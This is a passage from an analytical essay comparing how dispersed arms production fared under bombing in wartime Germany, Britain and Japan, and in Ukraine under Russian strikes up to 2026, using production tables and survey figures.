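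Good managers were even harder to find than workers, because each small site needed someone to run it and the army was taking men. Changing a design also became much harder. An engineer who altered a bracket now had to tell every site that made or fitted it, rather than one workshop, and some of those sites would have stocks of the old version. Firms reduced the confusion by having each plant concentrate on one sub-type of a fighter, but the aircraft maker Ernst Heinkel was still convinced that Saur had taken dispersal much too far.

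Milch blamed small plants and short production runs for most of the industry's low efficiency, which in 1944 was less than half the American level. Dispersal can't explain most of that gap. If German efficiency was 50% of the American level, eliminating the extra workers Frydag attributed to dispersal would have raised it only to 60%.

Dispersal also meant that more unfinished parts were on the move at any time:

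parts in transit = aircraft built per day × days in transit

Focke-Wulf's order was for 300 aircraft a month, or about ten a day, so each day in transit by rail tied up ten tails. If the journey grew from three days to ten, the assembly plant would miss a week's deliveries and build seventy fewer aircraft unless it had seventy spare tails, even if every train eventually arrived. When delays are unpredictable, a plant needs enough stock to cover a bad week. But the Jägerstab had drawn heavily on stocks of parts to raise output in 1944, which must have left less to cover late trains.

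### The attack on railways and canals

By 1944, workshops making sections of the same aircraft were sometimes several hundred miles apart. Their parts had to travel mainly by rail, because road transport carried less than 3% of German freight. The US Strategic Bombing Survey's *Summary Report* (1945) puts the share carried by canals and rivers at 21 to 26%.

In September and October 1944, Allied aircraft began attacking railways all over western Germany far more heavily than before. They hit bridges, lines, moving trains and marshalling yards, where crews sort wagons from many senders into trains for different destinations. Full trainloads of coal could largely avoid these yards, but wagons carrying parts such as fuselage sections had to go through them. Manufactured parts were therefore among the first goods affected, and dispersal had increased the number of these shipments.

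On 23 September bombers closed the Dortmund–Ems and Mittelland canals, which linked the Ruhr, Germany's main coal and steel district, with the north coast and central Germany. By 14 October the Rhine was closed as well, after a bomb set off a German demolition charge on a bridge at Cologne. Southern Germany then received no coal by water.

The Survey gives these figures for 1944 and early 1945:

| Date | Freight wagons loaded per week | Coal wagons supplied per day in the Ruhr | Tanks and related vehicles built in the month |
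|---|---|---|---|
| Early 1944 | – | 21,400 | – |
| August 1944 | 900,000 | – | 1,616 |
| September 1944 | – | 12,000 | 1,552 |
| October 1944 | 700,000 | – | 1,612 |
| November 1944 | – | – | 1,770 |
| December 1944 | 550,000 | – | 1,854 |
| January 1945 | – | 9,000 | – |
| February 1945 | – | Almost none | – |
| Early March 1945 | 214,000 | – | – |

The coal shortage made itself worse because locomotives also burned coal. The railways began confiscating coal they were supposed to deliver, but their stocks still fell from 18 days' supply in October to four and a half in February. By March, locomotives in parts of southern Germany stood idle for lack of coal, so the railways could deliver even less.

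Total output held up until November and then fell sharply in nearly every industry. The delay suggests that factories were drawing on their stocks. Steel production dropped from 2.57 million tons in July to 1 million in December, and lost territory accounted for about a third of the fall. Yet some industries still had plenty of steel at the end of the war.

Tanks don't fit the general pattern. Output reached its wartime peak in December and stayed fairly high through February, although the industry had dispersed much of its engine and component production. Military traffic had priority on the railways, which probably helped. The Survey's statement that the transport attack reduced "war production in all categories" can therefore be true of tanks only in the last weeks of the war.

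The Survey's reports conflict on aircraft production. The summary report says that Germany virtually stopped building aircraft other than jets in January 1945 for lack of petrol. The report on the aircraft industry lists 3,179 aircraft for that month, including 2,509 single-engine fighters, which were not jets. The second account is probably more accurate, since it rests on monthly production records. If it is right, the dispersed industry was still producing aircraft at nearly 80% of its July peak about four months after the heavy rail attacks began.

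The Survey concludes that dispersal "defeated its own purpose" because it depended entirely on transport. This fairly describes the last weeks, when assembly plants could not get engines or large sections. But a factory on a single site would also have stopped once it ran out of coal and steel. Dispersal protected aircraft production from bombs for most of a year, but it probably made production fail sooner once the railways broke down.

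The truck industry shows the danger of not dispersing. Three plants made most of Germany's trucks. One raid on 6 August 1944 knocked out the Opel plant at Brandenburg, which never recovered, and attacks in September and October ended truck production at Daimler-Benz. By December, truck output was about 35% of its average for the first half of the year.

### Aircraft without fuel or pilots

Dispersing the aircraft factories did nothing to protect the fuel that the aircraft needed. Germany's aviation petrol came from 13 large synthetic plants and a few smaller ones. American bombers first attacked them on 12 May 1944, and by July the Allies had hit every major plant.

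| Tons per month | Before the attacks | June 1944 | July 1944 | September 1944 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All synthetic fuel | 310,000 | 107,000 | – | 17,000 |
| Aviation petrol | 175,000 | – | 30,000 | 5,000 |

Hitler's government gave an emergency commissioner, Edmund Geilenberg, priority for men and materials. He used as many as 350,000 men to repair the fuel plants, disperse them and build new ones underground, almost as many as worked in the airframe firms' own plants. But synthetic fuel plants were huge and complex, and much harder to split up than aircraft factories. The new sites were still incomplete when the war ended.

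The same plants made much of Germany's nitrogen, which went into explosives as well as fertilizer. Monthly nitrogen output fell from about 75,000 tons to 20,000 during 1944, and factories eventually added rock salt to the explosive in shells.

Fuel stocks lasted about six months. The air force cut pilot training further, so it had more new fighters than pilots who could fly them well. In February and March 1945 the army massed 1,200 tanks against a Soviet bridgehead on the Vistula, but they ran out of petrol and Soviet troops overran them.

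Germany was short of good pilots partly because American escort fighters had shot down many experienced men early in 1944. German air generals told the Survey that they had only 80 operational aircraft to oppose the Normandy landings on 6 June, less than four weeks after the first raid on the fuel plants. The fuel shortage then made it much harder to train replacements.

A fighter that dispersal delayed in the spring of 1944 might have attacked Allied bombers or the invasion fleet, but by the autumn many extra fighters would have stood on the ground. Dispersal therefore probably did less military harm than the number of aircraft lost to it suggests.

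### Defects and their causes

Pilots and engineers often complained about German aircraft in the last year of the war. Weapons and Warfare quotes Dieter Lukesch, who commanded the first operational squadron of Ar 234 jet bombers, as saying that "hardly any" of the aircraft his unit received in July 1944 arrived without defects. Another Ar 234 pilot reported that crews had to take spare engines apart before using them because they could no longer trust the factory's checks. Bad welds in the rods that moved the ailerons, the control surfaces on the wings, briefly stopped production of the Ta 152, a fighter developed from the FW 190.

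After the war Hermann Göring, the former air force commander, blamed dispersal for the decline in quality. Adolf Galland, who had led the fighter arm, agreed. He told American interrogators that dispersal had interrupted the assembly lines, with control surfaces coming from one plant and fuselages from another, and that some construction took place in ruined halls or in the open air.

Göring and Galland both had reasons to blame dispersal. It was a response to Allied bombing, so blaming it drew attention away from Göring's failures, including years of low fighter orders. Galland could blame his pilots' defeats partly on their aircraft. He had less of a production record to defend than Göring, but he was not a factory manager and may not have known what caused a particular defect. The Survey complained that the senior officials it questioned all engaged in "buck passing".

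People closer to the aircraft tended to name other causes. Lukesch blamed hasty completion and a shortage of skilled labour. In September 1944 Heinkel compared the rough finish of German wings with the smooth finish of the American Mustang's wings and blamed poor training. The committee for airframes sent wing sections from crashed American aircraft round the factories as examples of good work.

Fuel may have caused some of the engine trouble. In August 1944 the Germans cut the final running-in time of new engines from two hours to half an hour, so inspectors had much less chance to find faults before the engines went into aircraft. New designs also have more defects than old ones, and many of the worst complaints concerned jets.

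Dispersal made defects harder to catch. Weapons and Warfare explains that the quality-control departments usually stayed at the main factories and could not check work properly at the scattered sites. The Survey is inconsistent about inspection, saying in one passage that firms generally kept up their standards and in another that inspection became less efficient under pressure. It accepts that mechanical failures destroyed some aircraft, but considers these losses relatively unimportant and judges that performance probably fell only slightly.

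Gallant (2018), an American Marine officer with experience of aircraft maintenance, reaches a much harsher verdict in his thesis, *The Effects of Poor Quality Assurance during German Aviation Manufacturing*. He argues that conscription of skilled workers, dispersal and slave labour left Germany with "a fleet of unusable aircraft by 1945". That goes too far, because some units were still flying that year and many of the grounded aircraft lacked only fuel.

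### Sabotage

By late 1944 foreign workers and prisoners made up almost half the airframe workforce, and many had good reason to want the aircraft to fail. Gallant finds that sabotage and poor workmanship by prisoners both lowered quality. The two effects are almost impossible to measure separately, because an exhausted, untrained prisoner's bad weld looks just like a deliberate one. Inspectors who rarely visited a site would have had little chance of catching either.

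His most extreme example is a Heinkel factory at Budzyn, in Poland, which used concentration camp prisoners. In three years it did not produce one aircraft that could fly. Sabotage alone is unlikely to explain such a complete failure, since other plants that relied heavily on forced labour built thousands of working aircraft. Bombing cannot explain it either, because the Germans had chosen Budzyn for being well out of the bombers' range.

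Weapons and Warfare argues that the workforce, more than dispersal, was the main reason quality kept falling. This seems likely, since even perfect transport and inspection would not have made starving prisoners work carefully or want to help Germany. Dispersal probably made the problem worse by spreading experienced supervisors more thinly.

### The suppliers of the Ju 88

Dividing up production does not have to make it less efficient. *Supplier networks in the German aircraft industry during World War II* (Scherner, Streb and Tilly, 2014) reconstructs the network of firms that supplied the Ju 88 bomber programme. It finds that aircraft makers outsourced much more of their work during the war, and that this protected production quite effectively against air raids and contributed to "enormous labour productivity growth" at most stages of production.

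After the war, when Germany could not build aircraft, the dispersed network that had made them became the basis of the West German car industry. Firms no longer had to hide from bombers, so they must have found the arrangement commercially worthwhile.

Buying parts from specialist suppliers is very different from breaking up a working factory, so these findings don't necessarily contradict Frydag and Milch. In 1944 a firm that dispersed usually spread its own machines and people over several branches. Each branch did part of the old plant's work in smaller quantities, with fewer experienced managers, and had to start up during the raids.

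A specialist supplier can make one part for several aircraft factories, in longer production runs than any of them could manage alone. It already has managers and a building, and it can set up its tools while the old source is still delivering. A second supplier protects the programme against bombing but splits the order, which gives up some of the benefit of long runs.

Junkers had worked out how to coordinate its suppliers before the heavy raids began. It controlled the design, provided at least the basic tools, organized inspection and managed the supply of materials. It also set the order in which subcontractors carried out each operation. In 1942 the government extended this system to other firms with direct contracts to build an aircraft under licence.

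Subcontractors appear to have needed less overhead than the aircraft firms, judging by the Survey's employment figures for October 1944. The aircraft firms' own plants, including the dispersed branches, had 131 indirect workers, such as inspectors and transport staff, for every 100 who worked directly on production. The subcontractors that reported their numbers had only 39. These figures overstate the subcontractors' advantage, because the aircraft firms did much of the design, tooling and inspection for them.

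The network accounts for only part of the growth in productivity that Scherner and colleagues describe. Fixed-price contracts and experience building the same models also made the firms more efficient. The suppliers also depended on the railways, so a duplicate factory could not get its parts to the assembly plant if no trains were running.

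## Early dispersal in Britain and late dispersal in Japan

Opening a second factory is much easier while the first is still producing. Britain began adding second sites for its aircraft industry in 1936, four years before German bombers attacked it in strength. Most Japanese aircraft firms began to disperse only in late 1944 or 1945, and many of their new sites never produced much. Timing explains part of the difference, but Japan was also under blockade and was bombed far more heavily.

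### Shadow factories

In 1936 the British Air Ministry started its shadow factory scheme. The state paid for new plants, and engineering and motor firms ran them for a fee. They were called shadow factories because they shadowed an established aircraft firm and worked from its designs, not because they were secret.

In the first group, Austin, Daimler, Rover, Standard and Rootes each made some of the parts for a Bristol aero-engine. The ministry wanted more engines, and the arrangement did little to protect production, because losing one factory could have stopped the whole group. Lord Nuffield, the head of Morris Motors, thought each firm should build complete engines and stayed out. Later plants gave more protection, because by 1941 factories in Derby, Crewe, Glasgow and Manchester were all making the Merlin, the engine of the Spitfire and Hurricane fighters.

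Nuffield agreed in 1938 to build and run a huge Spitfire factory at Castle Bromwich, near Birmingham. The government ordered 1,000 aircraft, but by May 1940 the factory had not finished one. Nuffield's managers were used to making cars in long runs to a fixed design, whereas the Spitfire's wing was hard to build and its designers often changed details. Lord Beaverbrook, the new minister of aircraft production, handed the plant to Vickers-Armstrongs, which owned the Spitfire's designer, Supermarine. The plant delivered 10 Spitfires in June, 23 in July, 37 in August and 56 in September. By the end of the war it had built about 12,000, more than half of all the Spitfires made.

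Castle Bromwich took nearly two years to deliver its first aircraft, mostly in peacetime and without any bombing. If Britain had started building the factory when the war broke out, it could not have delivered any aircraft in 1940.

### Spitfires from garages and laundries

In September 1940 Supermarine was building about 100 Spitfires a month, mainly at two works beside the River Itchen in Southampton. German bombers attacked on 24 September and returned two days later to wreck both works. The raids killed scores of people, many of them skilled aircraft workers. But most of the machine tools survived, and the firm had already moved some of its jigs and tools elsewhere.

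Beaverbrook ordered Supermarine to disperse completely. Officials requisitioned garages, a laundry, a bus depot and other small works in and around Southampton, and then farther away in Salisbury, Trowbridge and Reading. Each area had workshops for the main sections of the aircraft and at least one airfield where crews assembled them. The design staff moved to a country house, Hursley Park. Counts of the sites vary, but there were about 35 by the end of 1940 and more than 60 later in the war.

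The first of these workshops were producing within weeks, though full recovery probably took until 1941. The amount of aircraft production lost is uncertain, partly because the assembly shop at Eastleigh airport could still finish Spitfires from parts already made. Supermarine normally built about 25 aircraft a week, so a complete stoppage of six weeks would have reduced output by about 150.

The loss is barely visible in the national figures. Britain built 467 fighters in September and 469 in October. Castle Bromwich was still increasing its output, and the Hurricane, which other firms made, was being built in larger numbers than the Spitfire. With these other sources of fighters, the air force could wait while Supermarine spent the autumn fitting out garages.

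### Coventry

On the night of 14 November 1940 about 450 German bombers dropped some 500 tons of high explosive, along with thousands of incendiaries, on Coventry, a centre of the motor and aircraft industries. They killed more than 550 people and damaged about 20 important factories, over half of which did aircraft work. Damage to buildings and the loss of gas, water and electricity stopped many plants.

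Some of Coventry's factories were partly working again within days of the attack, and the city's output had largely recovered in about six weeks. Several of the newest shadow factories stood on the edge of the city or outside it, away from the worst of the bombing. There was also time to make repairs, because the Germans did not attack Coventry heavily again until April 1941. Repair crews at Leuna, the German synthetic oil plant, never had such a long break between attacks.

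### Japan's large aircraft plants

*Supplier Networks and Aircraft Production in Wartime Japan* (Okazaki, 2010) estimates that Japan's aircraft industry grew from about 8% of manufacturing output in 1941 to 34% in 1944. The next table combines Okazaki's figures with those of the United States Strategic Bombing Survey. The engine averages are approximate because they are calculated from one naval depot's output and its share of the national total.

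| Period | Airframes per month | Engines per month |
|---|---|---|
| January 1939 | 306 | – |
| First nine months of the war with America | 642 (average) | – |
| 1943 | – | about 2,400 (average) |
| May 1944 | 2,541 | – |
| September 1944 | 2,572 (peak) | – |
| 1944 | – | about 4,100 (average) |
| July 1945 | about 1,030 | 25% of the 1944 peak, probably a little over 1,000 |

Much of this output came from a few very large plants. The City of Musashino's *Musashino Air Raids and Nakajima Aircraft Co* describes an engine works west of Tokyo that employed over 50,000 people, ran day and night and built nearly 30% of Japan's engines of its type. Six of the country's most important aircraft targets were in or just outside Nagoya, where 13 plants produced more than 63% of all industrial output.

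Aircraft firms bought many parts from outside suppliers. Okazaki finds that Mitsubishi's Nagoya works could expand because its network of suppliers grew and spread over a wider area. But many suppliers were in large cities that were later firebombed, and the works could assemble aircraft only as fast as certain special parts arrived.

### The first raids

In the summer of 1944 American forces captured the Mariana Islands, which put Tokyo and Nagoya within range of the new B-29 bomber. The B-29s made their first raid from there on 24 November, against the Musashino engine works.

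Bombers and carrier aircraft attacked the Musashino works eight times between November and mid-April, but these early raids damaged only about 9% of its machinery in total, according to the city's table, which draws on Survey data. According to the city's account, the raid of 17 February destroyed the eastern half of the works. In the table, however, that day's damage covers a quarter of the buildings but only about 3% of the machinery, so most of the machines were probably still usable, as they were in bombed German factories.

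The first raids had a much greater effect on the factories' managers and the government. Before 9 March 1945 the B-29s from the Marianas dropped only 7,180 tons of bombs on Japan, and less than a tenth of them hit the target areas. But the Survey found that these raids were enough to convince the Japanese that the main engine plants would eventually be destroyed completely. They began a "wholesale and hasty dispersal program" before the tunnels, buildings, railway spurs and power lines were ready, whereas Germany at least had the tunnels at Nordhausen.

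The Survey reports that by mid-1944 better-informed Japanese leaders knew what bombing had done to Germany and could foresee the same in Japan. They did not disperse factories sooner because the armed forces urgently needed aircraft, and factories build fewer while they are being moved.

The army and navy started moving their own plants a little earlier than private firms did, according to the United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Army Air Arsenal and Navy Air Depots* (1947). The army arsenal near Tokyo began transferring its engine work to Kanazawa, on the other side of the main island, in August 1944, before any bombs had fallen nearby. The move still contributed to a sharp fall in the military plants' engine output. The naval depot at Hiro began to move in January 1945, about a year after it drew up elaborate plans.

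### Kawanishi disperses to 32 sites

Kawanishi, Japan's tenth-largest aircraft maker, built fighters, bombers and flying boats for the navy. Its four plants were within 40 miles of one another in the Osaka–Kobe area. Three assembled aircraft, and the fourth, Takarazuka, supplied machined parts and gun turrets. The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *Kawanishi Aircraft Co* (1947) gives the number of sites in use or planned for each plant by the end of the war.

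| Plant | Dispersal sites | Dispersal began | Main direct attack, 1945 | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naruo | 8 | October 1944 | 9 June | Heavy |
| Konan | 5 | Early 1945 | 11 May | Its worst of the war |
| Himeji | 6 | Early 1945 | 22 June | Most of the plant levelled |
| Takarazuka | 13 | Early 1945 | Late July | 80% destroyed |

The firm used whatever space it could get, including tunnels, schools, woollen mills, department-store basements and the arches under elevated railways. Navy construction crews did much of the digging and building, and often supplied all the labour and materials.

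Transport was the main bottleneck. Factories of every kind were dispersing at once, the railways could not carry everything, and there were too few trucks to carry the rest. Workers and their families also needed housing near the more remote sites.

The simultaneous moves also made missing parts harder to replace. When one of Kawanishi's own shops was in transit, the firm would normally have got the parts from a subcontractor, but the subcontractor was often moving too. Focke-Wulf could get tails from two other German firms in 1944 only because those firms were still working.

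Company officials estimated that Kawanishi lost 20% of its production to dispersal, although the programme was only about half complete when the war ended. Much of the loss came from the move itself and would have ended with it, so completing the programme would not necessarily have doubled the loss. The estimate is probably too high, because the managers who made it were explaining their own shortfall.

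Kawanishi had more time to disperse than most firms. Seven months passed between the first moves from Naruo and the first direct attack on any Kawanishi plant, and eight before bombers directly attacked Naruo itself. But when the war ended, the company had not started construction at three of Naruo's eight dispersal sites. Supermarine was producing in some of its garages within weeks. Kawanishi's fighter parts were not much harder to make than Supermarine's, so rail congestion and material shortages probably explain most of the difference.

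### Why Japanese output fell

According to Okazaki, airframe production started to decline in October 1944, before the raids from the Marianas began in late November, so those raids cannot have started the decline. The Survey traces the first fall in engine output to mid-1944, when shortages of the cobalt, nickel and chrome used in special steels began to limit production. One naval depot had also been making an engine with serious defects, and other factories lost output while changing to new models.

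The supply of aluminium was also failing. American submarines and aircraft had sunk most of the ships that brought in bauxite, the ore of aluminium. Imports fell from 136,000 tons in the second quarter of 1944 to 30,000 in the third, and only 3,000 tons remained in stock. Factories could keep going for some months on metal already in the supply chain. The Survey estimates that even without any bombing of Japan, the blockade would have reduced the country's war production to 40 to 50% below its 1944 peak by August 1945.

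By July 1945 airframe output was 60% below its peak and engine output 75% below. Subtracting the estimated effect of the blockade leaves 10 to 20 percentage points of the fall in airframes, and 25 to 35 points of the fall in engines, to be explained by other causes. These figures are rough because the estimate covers all war production. Aircraft had priority for scarce materials, so the blockade alone might have reduced their output by less than the estimate.

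According to the Survey, the continuing effects of dispersal, rather than the blockade, were the main limit on airframe production that month. Raids made these effects worse by destroying many plants before they had finished moving. Aluminium would have become the limit if output had been any higher. A shortage of special steels had been the main limit on engine production, but by July damaged and half-moved plants could not use even the small amounts available.

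The effects of dispersal are harder to separate from those of direct damage, because the two happened together. Okazaki cites the Survey's finding that aircraft plants lost more output through dismantling, moving and setting up again than through direct attack. The reports on individual plants mostly support this. The army arsenal had moved most of its work before it was raided, and suffered more from the move than from the bombs. According to the Survey, production losses at the Hiro depot might have been due as much to dispersal as to the attacks.

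At the Omura naval depot in the south, bombing did more of the harm. A heavy raid by B-29s from China on 25 October 1944 ended engine production there, and the depot never again built more than eight aircraft in a month. However, it was also dispersing and trying to introduce new models.

Among larger factories surveyed in 39 Japanese cities, those damaged by bombs were producing 27% of their peak output in July 1945, and undamaged ones were producing 54%. The average for all of them was 35%. The summary report, reprinted by Air University Press, calls the gap between 54% and 35% a conservative measure of the effect of bombing. That seems fair, since absenteeism and broken supply lines also reduced output at undamaged factories.

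### The earthquake and the burnt workshops

An earthquake struck the Nagoya area on 7 December 1944, six days before the first of the 21 air attacks on the city. A second earthquake followed in January. Tsuchida reports in *Tonankai and Mikawa Earthquakes in the Final Stage of WW II* that the two killed about 4,500 people in central Japan and that censors hid the damage. Okazaki says that the December earthquake and the bombing both badly damaged Mitsubishi's Nagoya works. The company then evacuated its plants to at least six prefectures and eventually split the works into four establishments.

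The United States Strategic Bombing Survey's *The Effects of Air Attack on the City of Nagoya* (1947) attributes the city's rapid decline mainly to precision raids. Its conclusions discuss area raids, raw materials and labour separately, but not the earthquake. The earthquake must have caused some of the loss that they attribute to bombs and the dispersal that followed, but its share cannot be determined from the production figures.

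From 9 March 1945 the B-29s also burned whole districts of Japanese cities. Plants with fewer than 250 workers produced half of Tokyo's industrial output, and many stood among wooden houses. The loss of these plants seriously reduced production of radar and radio equipment, which depended on them for parts.

The fires made less difference to aircraft production in Nagoya. By the time workshops there burned, the aircraft plants they supplied were already damaged, half empty or short of materials, and so needed fewer parts. The Survey believes that the fire raids would have had a very large effect if the larger plants had still been working normally. Even a well-dispersed aircraft industry would have struggled without parts from small workshops.

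### How much did timing matter?

| | Britain | Japan |
|---|---|---|
| Warning time | About four years from the first shadow factories to the heavy raids of 1940 | About four months from the loss of the Marianas to the first raids from there |
| Duplicate plant | Castle Bromwich; several Merlin factories; other firms building fighters | Some new works from 1941, but little spare capacity |
| Transport | Short journeys, many by road | Main railways largely undamaged but overloaded |
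| Imports | Reduced by German submarines but never cut off | Oil, iron ore and bauxite almost completely cut off by 1945 |
| Bombs on the home islands | About 74,000 tons in the whole war, including flying bombs and rockets | 160,800 tons, nearly all in the last nine months |

Britain's most useful early step was to build additional plants rather than move existing ones. Supermarine dispersed after the raids, and in that sense it was later than Kawanishi. Britain could absorb the disruption of a late move because Castle Bromwich was already delivering aircraft. Japan had also started adding plants. In 1941 the army and navy told aircraft firms to expand, and Mitsubishi founded new works at Kumamoto and Okayama, far from Nagoya. But the forces needed everything the new plants could build, so there was no surplus to make up for production lost during a move.

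Spare plant is also of little use without materials. Japan had the capacity to make 13.6 million tons of steel in 1944 but produced only 5.9 million, because it lacked coking coal and good ore. Britain relied on imports nearly as much and got most of its aluminium from Canada, but enough ships got through to keep its factories supplied.

If the Japanese had dispersed a year earlier, they would probably have built more aircraft in the first half of 1945, but the gain would not have lasted long. The Survey judges that air attacks brought forward Nagoya's decline by only a few months, since the shortage of raw materials would have forced output down to nearly the same level anyway. This finding deserves some trust because the Survey was carried out by the bombers' own side, which had no reason to play down what bombing had achieved. Even perfectly timed dispersal could have gained only a limited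 amount, because it would not have relieved the shortage of raw materials such as bauxite.

Britain also faced far lighter bombing, so timing cannot explain the whole difference between the two countries. In July 1945 alone the Americans dropped 42,700 tons of bombs on Japan, more than the Germans dropped on Britain in all of 1940. But heavy bombing does not explain how the Japanese failure began, because the hurried dispersal started when the raids were still small and inaccurate. With spare plants and open sea lanes, Japan might have got through that first winter as Britain had.

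It is much less likely that Britain's arrangements would have survived the bombing that Japan suffered in 1945. More than half of all Spitfires came from Castle Bromwich, a single very large factory whose location was known. German bombers hit it in 1940, but with far less force than the Americans later used against Japanese aircraft plants.

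## Ukraine's dispersed arms production under Russian strikes

Ukraine has built a large arms industry since Russia's full-scale invasion of February 2022, nearly all of it within range of Russian missiles and drones. The country has no region as safe as the Urals were in 1941. Its arms firms have therefore dispersed their production, hidden it and put some of it underground, and since 2025 they have begun producing in other European countries.

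### Five, ten or fifteen sites

Much of the public information about these arrangements comes from one set of interviews in Business Insider's *Ukraine Splits up Weapons Making, Warns Europe Must Do the Same* (2026). Misha Rudominski, who runs Himera, a maker of secure communications systems, said that many companies divide production among "5, 10, 15 locations", often with only a few dozen people at each. Himera keeps its stock at a separate location, so that no single site is worth attacking with a Russian missile. The head of sales at Krattworks, an Estonian firm whose drones Ukraine uses, said that some major Ukrainian drone makers work at more than 15 sites.

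Other outlets repeated the interviews that month. The Ukrainian agency UNIAN credited Business Insider, and HuffPost's *Las fábricas de armas ucranianas se reparten en hasta 15 sedes* used the same quotations, so neither article independently confirms the account. HuffPost adds that some firms test their products at a third site, a detail that is not in the Business Insider article.

Ark Robotics, which makes drones and ground robots, produces different components at different sites. Its chief executive, who uses the pseudonym Achi for safety, said he would love to build one huge factory instead. Splitting a product into parts does not by itself protect production, as the arithmetic in the first section showed. Frontline Robotics, a maker of drones and remote-controlled gun turrets with more than 400 employees, claims that it "can endure the loss of any site" and has made its operations as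 easy to move as possible. That claim can be true only if the company has spare stocks or a second source for everything important.

Fire Point is the best-known Ukrainian maker of long-range weapons. In TWZ's *Ukraine’s Fire Point CEO On How It’s Making Missiles And Drones*, an interview from the summer of 2026, its chief executive, Iryna Terekh, said that the company had 90 sites and made the same critical components in two, three or four places.

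To take invented figures, if 90 sites made 90 different parts and each site worked 95% of the time, all of them would be working at once only 1% of the time. If they made 30 parts instead, with three sites for each and any one of the three able to meet the whole need, all 30 parts would be available at once more than 99% of the time. But much of that capacity would stand idle when nothing went wrong. Terekh said "the logistics are hell", and mentioned the extra investment and the time lost in moving parts around.

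### Underground sites and factories abroad

Rudominski said larger sites are rare unless underground. Viktoria Kulchytska, commercial director of the drone maker Trypillian, told RBC-Ukraine in July 2026 that firms place production lines in different cities, build underground complexes, camouflage their sites and move some processes abroad. In her view, no single measure is enough, so everyone combines them.

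Moving arms production underground makes more sense for Ukraine, whose war is in its fifth year, than it did for Germany in 1944. Messerschmitt's tunnel at Kematen would have needed more than three years of production to catch up with a cheap forest factory, and the German war economy had only one year left.

Producing arms abroad became Ukrainian policy in June 2025 with the launch of the Build with Ukraine programme. OSW's *Build with Ukraine* (2026) describes joint ventures in which Ukrainian firms contribute staff and know-how and Western partners contribute capital, technology and buildings. In July Ukraine signed an agreement with Denmark that allowed Ukrainian arms production on Danish territory, The Kyiv Independent reported. The Insider's *One foot in NATO* counts at least 47 joint-project deals between Ukrainian firms and partners elsewhere in Europe by the end of June 2026.

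Fewer factories than that are working. Frontline Robotics and the German firm Quantum Systems opened a plant near Munich in February 2026 and made their first delivery to Ukraine around early April. Kyiv Post reports that Ukrspecsystems, another drone maker, has opened a factory in Britain. But The Kyiv Independent's *Despite hype, Ukraine’s drone makers decry unclear path to Europe-based defense production* records complaints from the industry. Kulchytska said that every such project needs its own legal agreements.

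Moving work to Germany or Denmark resembles the Soviet evacuation, except that the new plants are still within range of Russian missiles. The Insider argues that Moscow is unlikely to risk striking them because they are in NATO countries. That seems right for open missile attacks, but the argument is weaker for sabotage or assassination. Business Insider notes that a NATO official has confirmed a Russian plot to kill the head of Rheinmetall, a German arms maker that supplies Ukraine.

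### How much Ukraine produces

Wartime secrecy leaves gaps in the figures, and many of the published numbers describe what factories could make if someone paid for it. *More European Countries Turn to Ukraine for Defense Answers in 2026*, from the Ukrainian government-backed outlet UNITED24 Media, puts Ukraine's weapons production capacity at $55 billion, compared with about $1 billion in 2021. *Ukraine's Long-Term Path to Success*, from the American Institute for the Study of War (ISW), finds that Ukraine was already making more weapons at the start of 2024 than before the invasion, despite Russian efforts to cripple the industry. Drone output is easier to quantify. In September 2025, Michigan Public (2025) reported that Ukraine expected to make more than 4 million drones that year, many of them costing $1,000 or less.

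| Period | Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | About $1 billion a year | Capacity, all weapons |
| Start of 2024 | Above the pre-invasion level | Output, without a number |
| 2025 | More than 4 million drones | Output expected for the year |
| 2026 | $55 billion a year | Capacity, all weapons |
| Summer 2026 | Seven Flamingo cruise missiles a day | One firm's claimed capacity, which it was not using fully |

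The available figures for artillery cover delivery time and price more than quantity. According to the Jamestown Foundation's *Russia’s War Transforms Ukraine Into a World Leading Military Producer*, Ukrainian firms deliver a howitzer in 60 days for $2.5 million, while Western buyers wait several years and pay $4.3 million.

PBS's *Ukraine becoming the Silicon Valley of defense* reported that Fire Point was making roughly 100 of its FP-1 long-range drones a day at $55,000 each. At that rate, a year's output of the FP-1 alone would be worth about $2 billion, twice the capacity of the entire Ukrainian arms industry in 2021. By the summer of 2026, Terekh spoke of 300 a day as if that were normal for the simpler version.

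Ukraine's experience shows that an industry can grow very fast while it is scattered and under attack. It doesn't prove that dispersal caused the growth, since money, demand and new designs would have raised output anyway. German aircraft production also grew under these conditions for a few months in 1944, but Ukraine's growth has lasted for years, though mainly in much simpler products.

### Drones, shells and rocket motors

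Building a small drone takes little more than a workbench, light parts and somebody who can assemble them. OPB's *Ukraine’s DIY drone makers are helping fighters on the front lines* (2025) describes a workshop in a basement flat in Kyiv, whose owner knew of at least 15 others like it in the city. Each workshop makes complete drones, so if a missile destroyed one, the others could keep working. Dispersal works best for interchangeable sites like these. Livingstone's *‘Infrastructure is the weapon’* (2026) reports that several start-ups want to go further and fit a production line for interceptor drones into a shipping container.

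Shells and armoured vehicles need heavier equipment, but firms can still separate some of the steps. *Secretive Ukrainian arms production a 'threat' for Russia, says manufacturer* (Burridge, 2024) reports on a visit to Ukrainian Armor, which makes mortars, shells and armoured vehicles and had spread its production thinly over several sites. Explosives production is harder to disperse, because a workshop that fills shells or mixes propellant has to stand apart from its neighbours in case of an accident. It can't easily be hidden in a basement or an ordinary industrial estate.

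Large rocket motors seem to be the most difficult case. The motor of the FP-9, a ballistic missile that Fire Point is developing to reach Moscow, holds 4.6 tons of solid fuel, and the company had to create a set of factories to make it. Mixing, casting and curing the fuel is dangerous and requires special equipment. Ukraine already had a solid-fuel plant at Pavlohrad, but Terekh said that it was under constant attack and that the missile programme would have no future without an alternative. Fire Point built several new casting plants in Ukraine and one in Denmark.

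Fire Point has also tried to avoid depending on one engine. Its Flamingo cruise missile can fly with five different types, most of them presumably second-hand, since the company describes its supply as a stock of used engines. The company was also assembling the first ten prototypes of its own engine, which it hoped to mass-produce in 2027. German engineers similarly reduced their dependence on ball bearings, but they did it by redesigning existing equipment, while Fire Point allowed for substitutes in the original design.

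### Russian claims about Fire Point

Terekh says that Ukraine uses the FP-1 for 60% of its strikes deep inside Russia. So even with 90 sites, Ukraine depends heavily on one company, and Russia has good reason to concentrate on it. The table lists Russian claims from the second half of 2026.

| Date | Claim |
|---|---|
| 28 August | The Defence Ministry says it hit a site that made and stored chemicals for Flamingo boosters and warheads |
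| 3 October | An unnamed source says the company has practically ceased to exist and works from 70 small workshops |
| 7 October | The ministry says it hit firms working for Fire Point in Kyiv and six regions |
| Later in October | The ministry says it hit a drone workshop, other parts makers and two electricity substations |
| November | The ministry says it hit a Flamingo assembly site |

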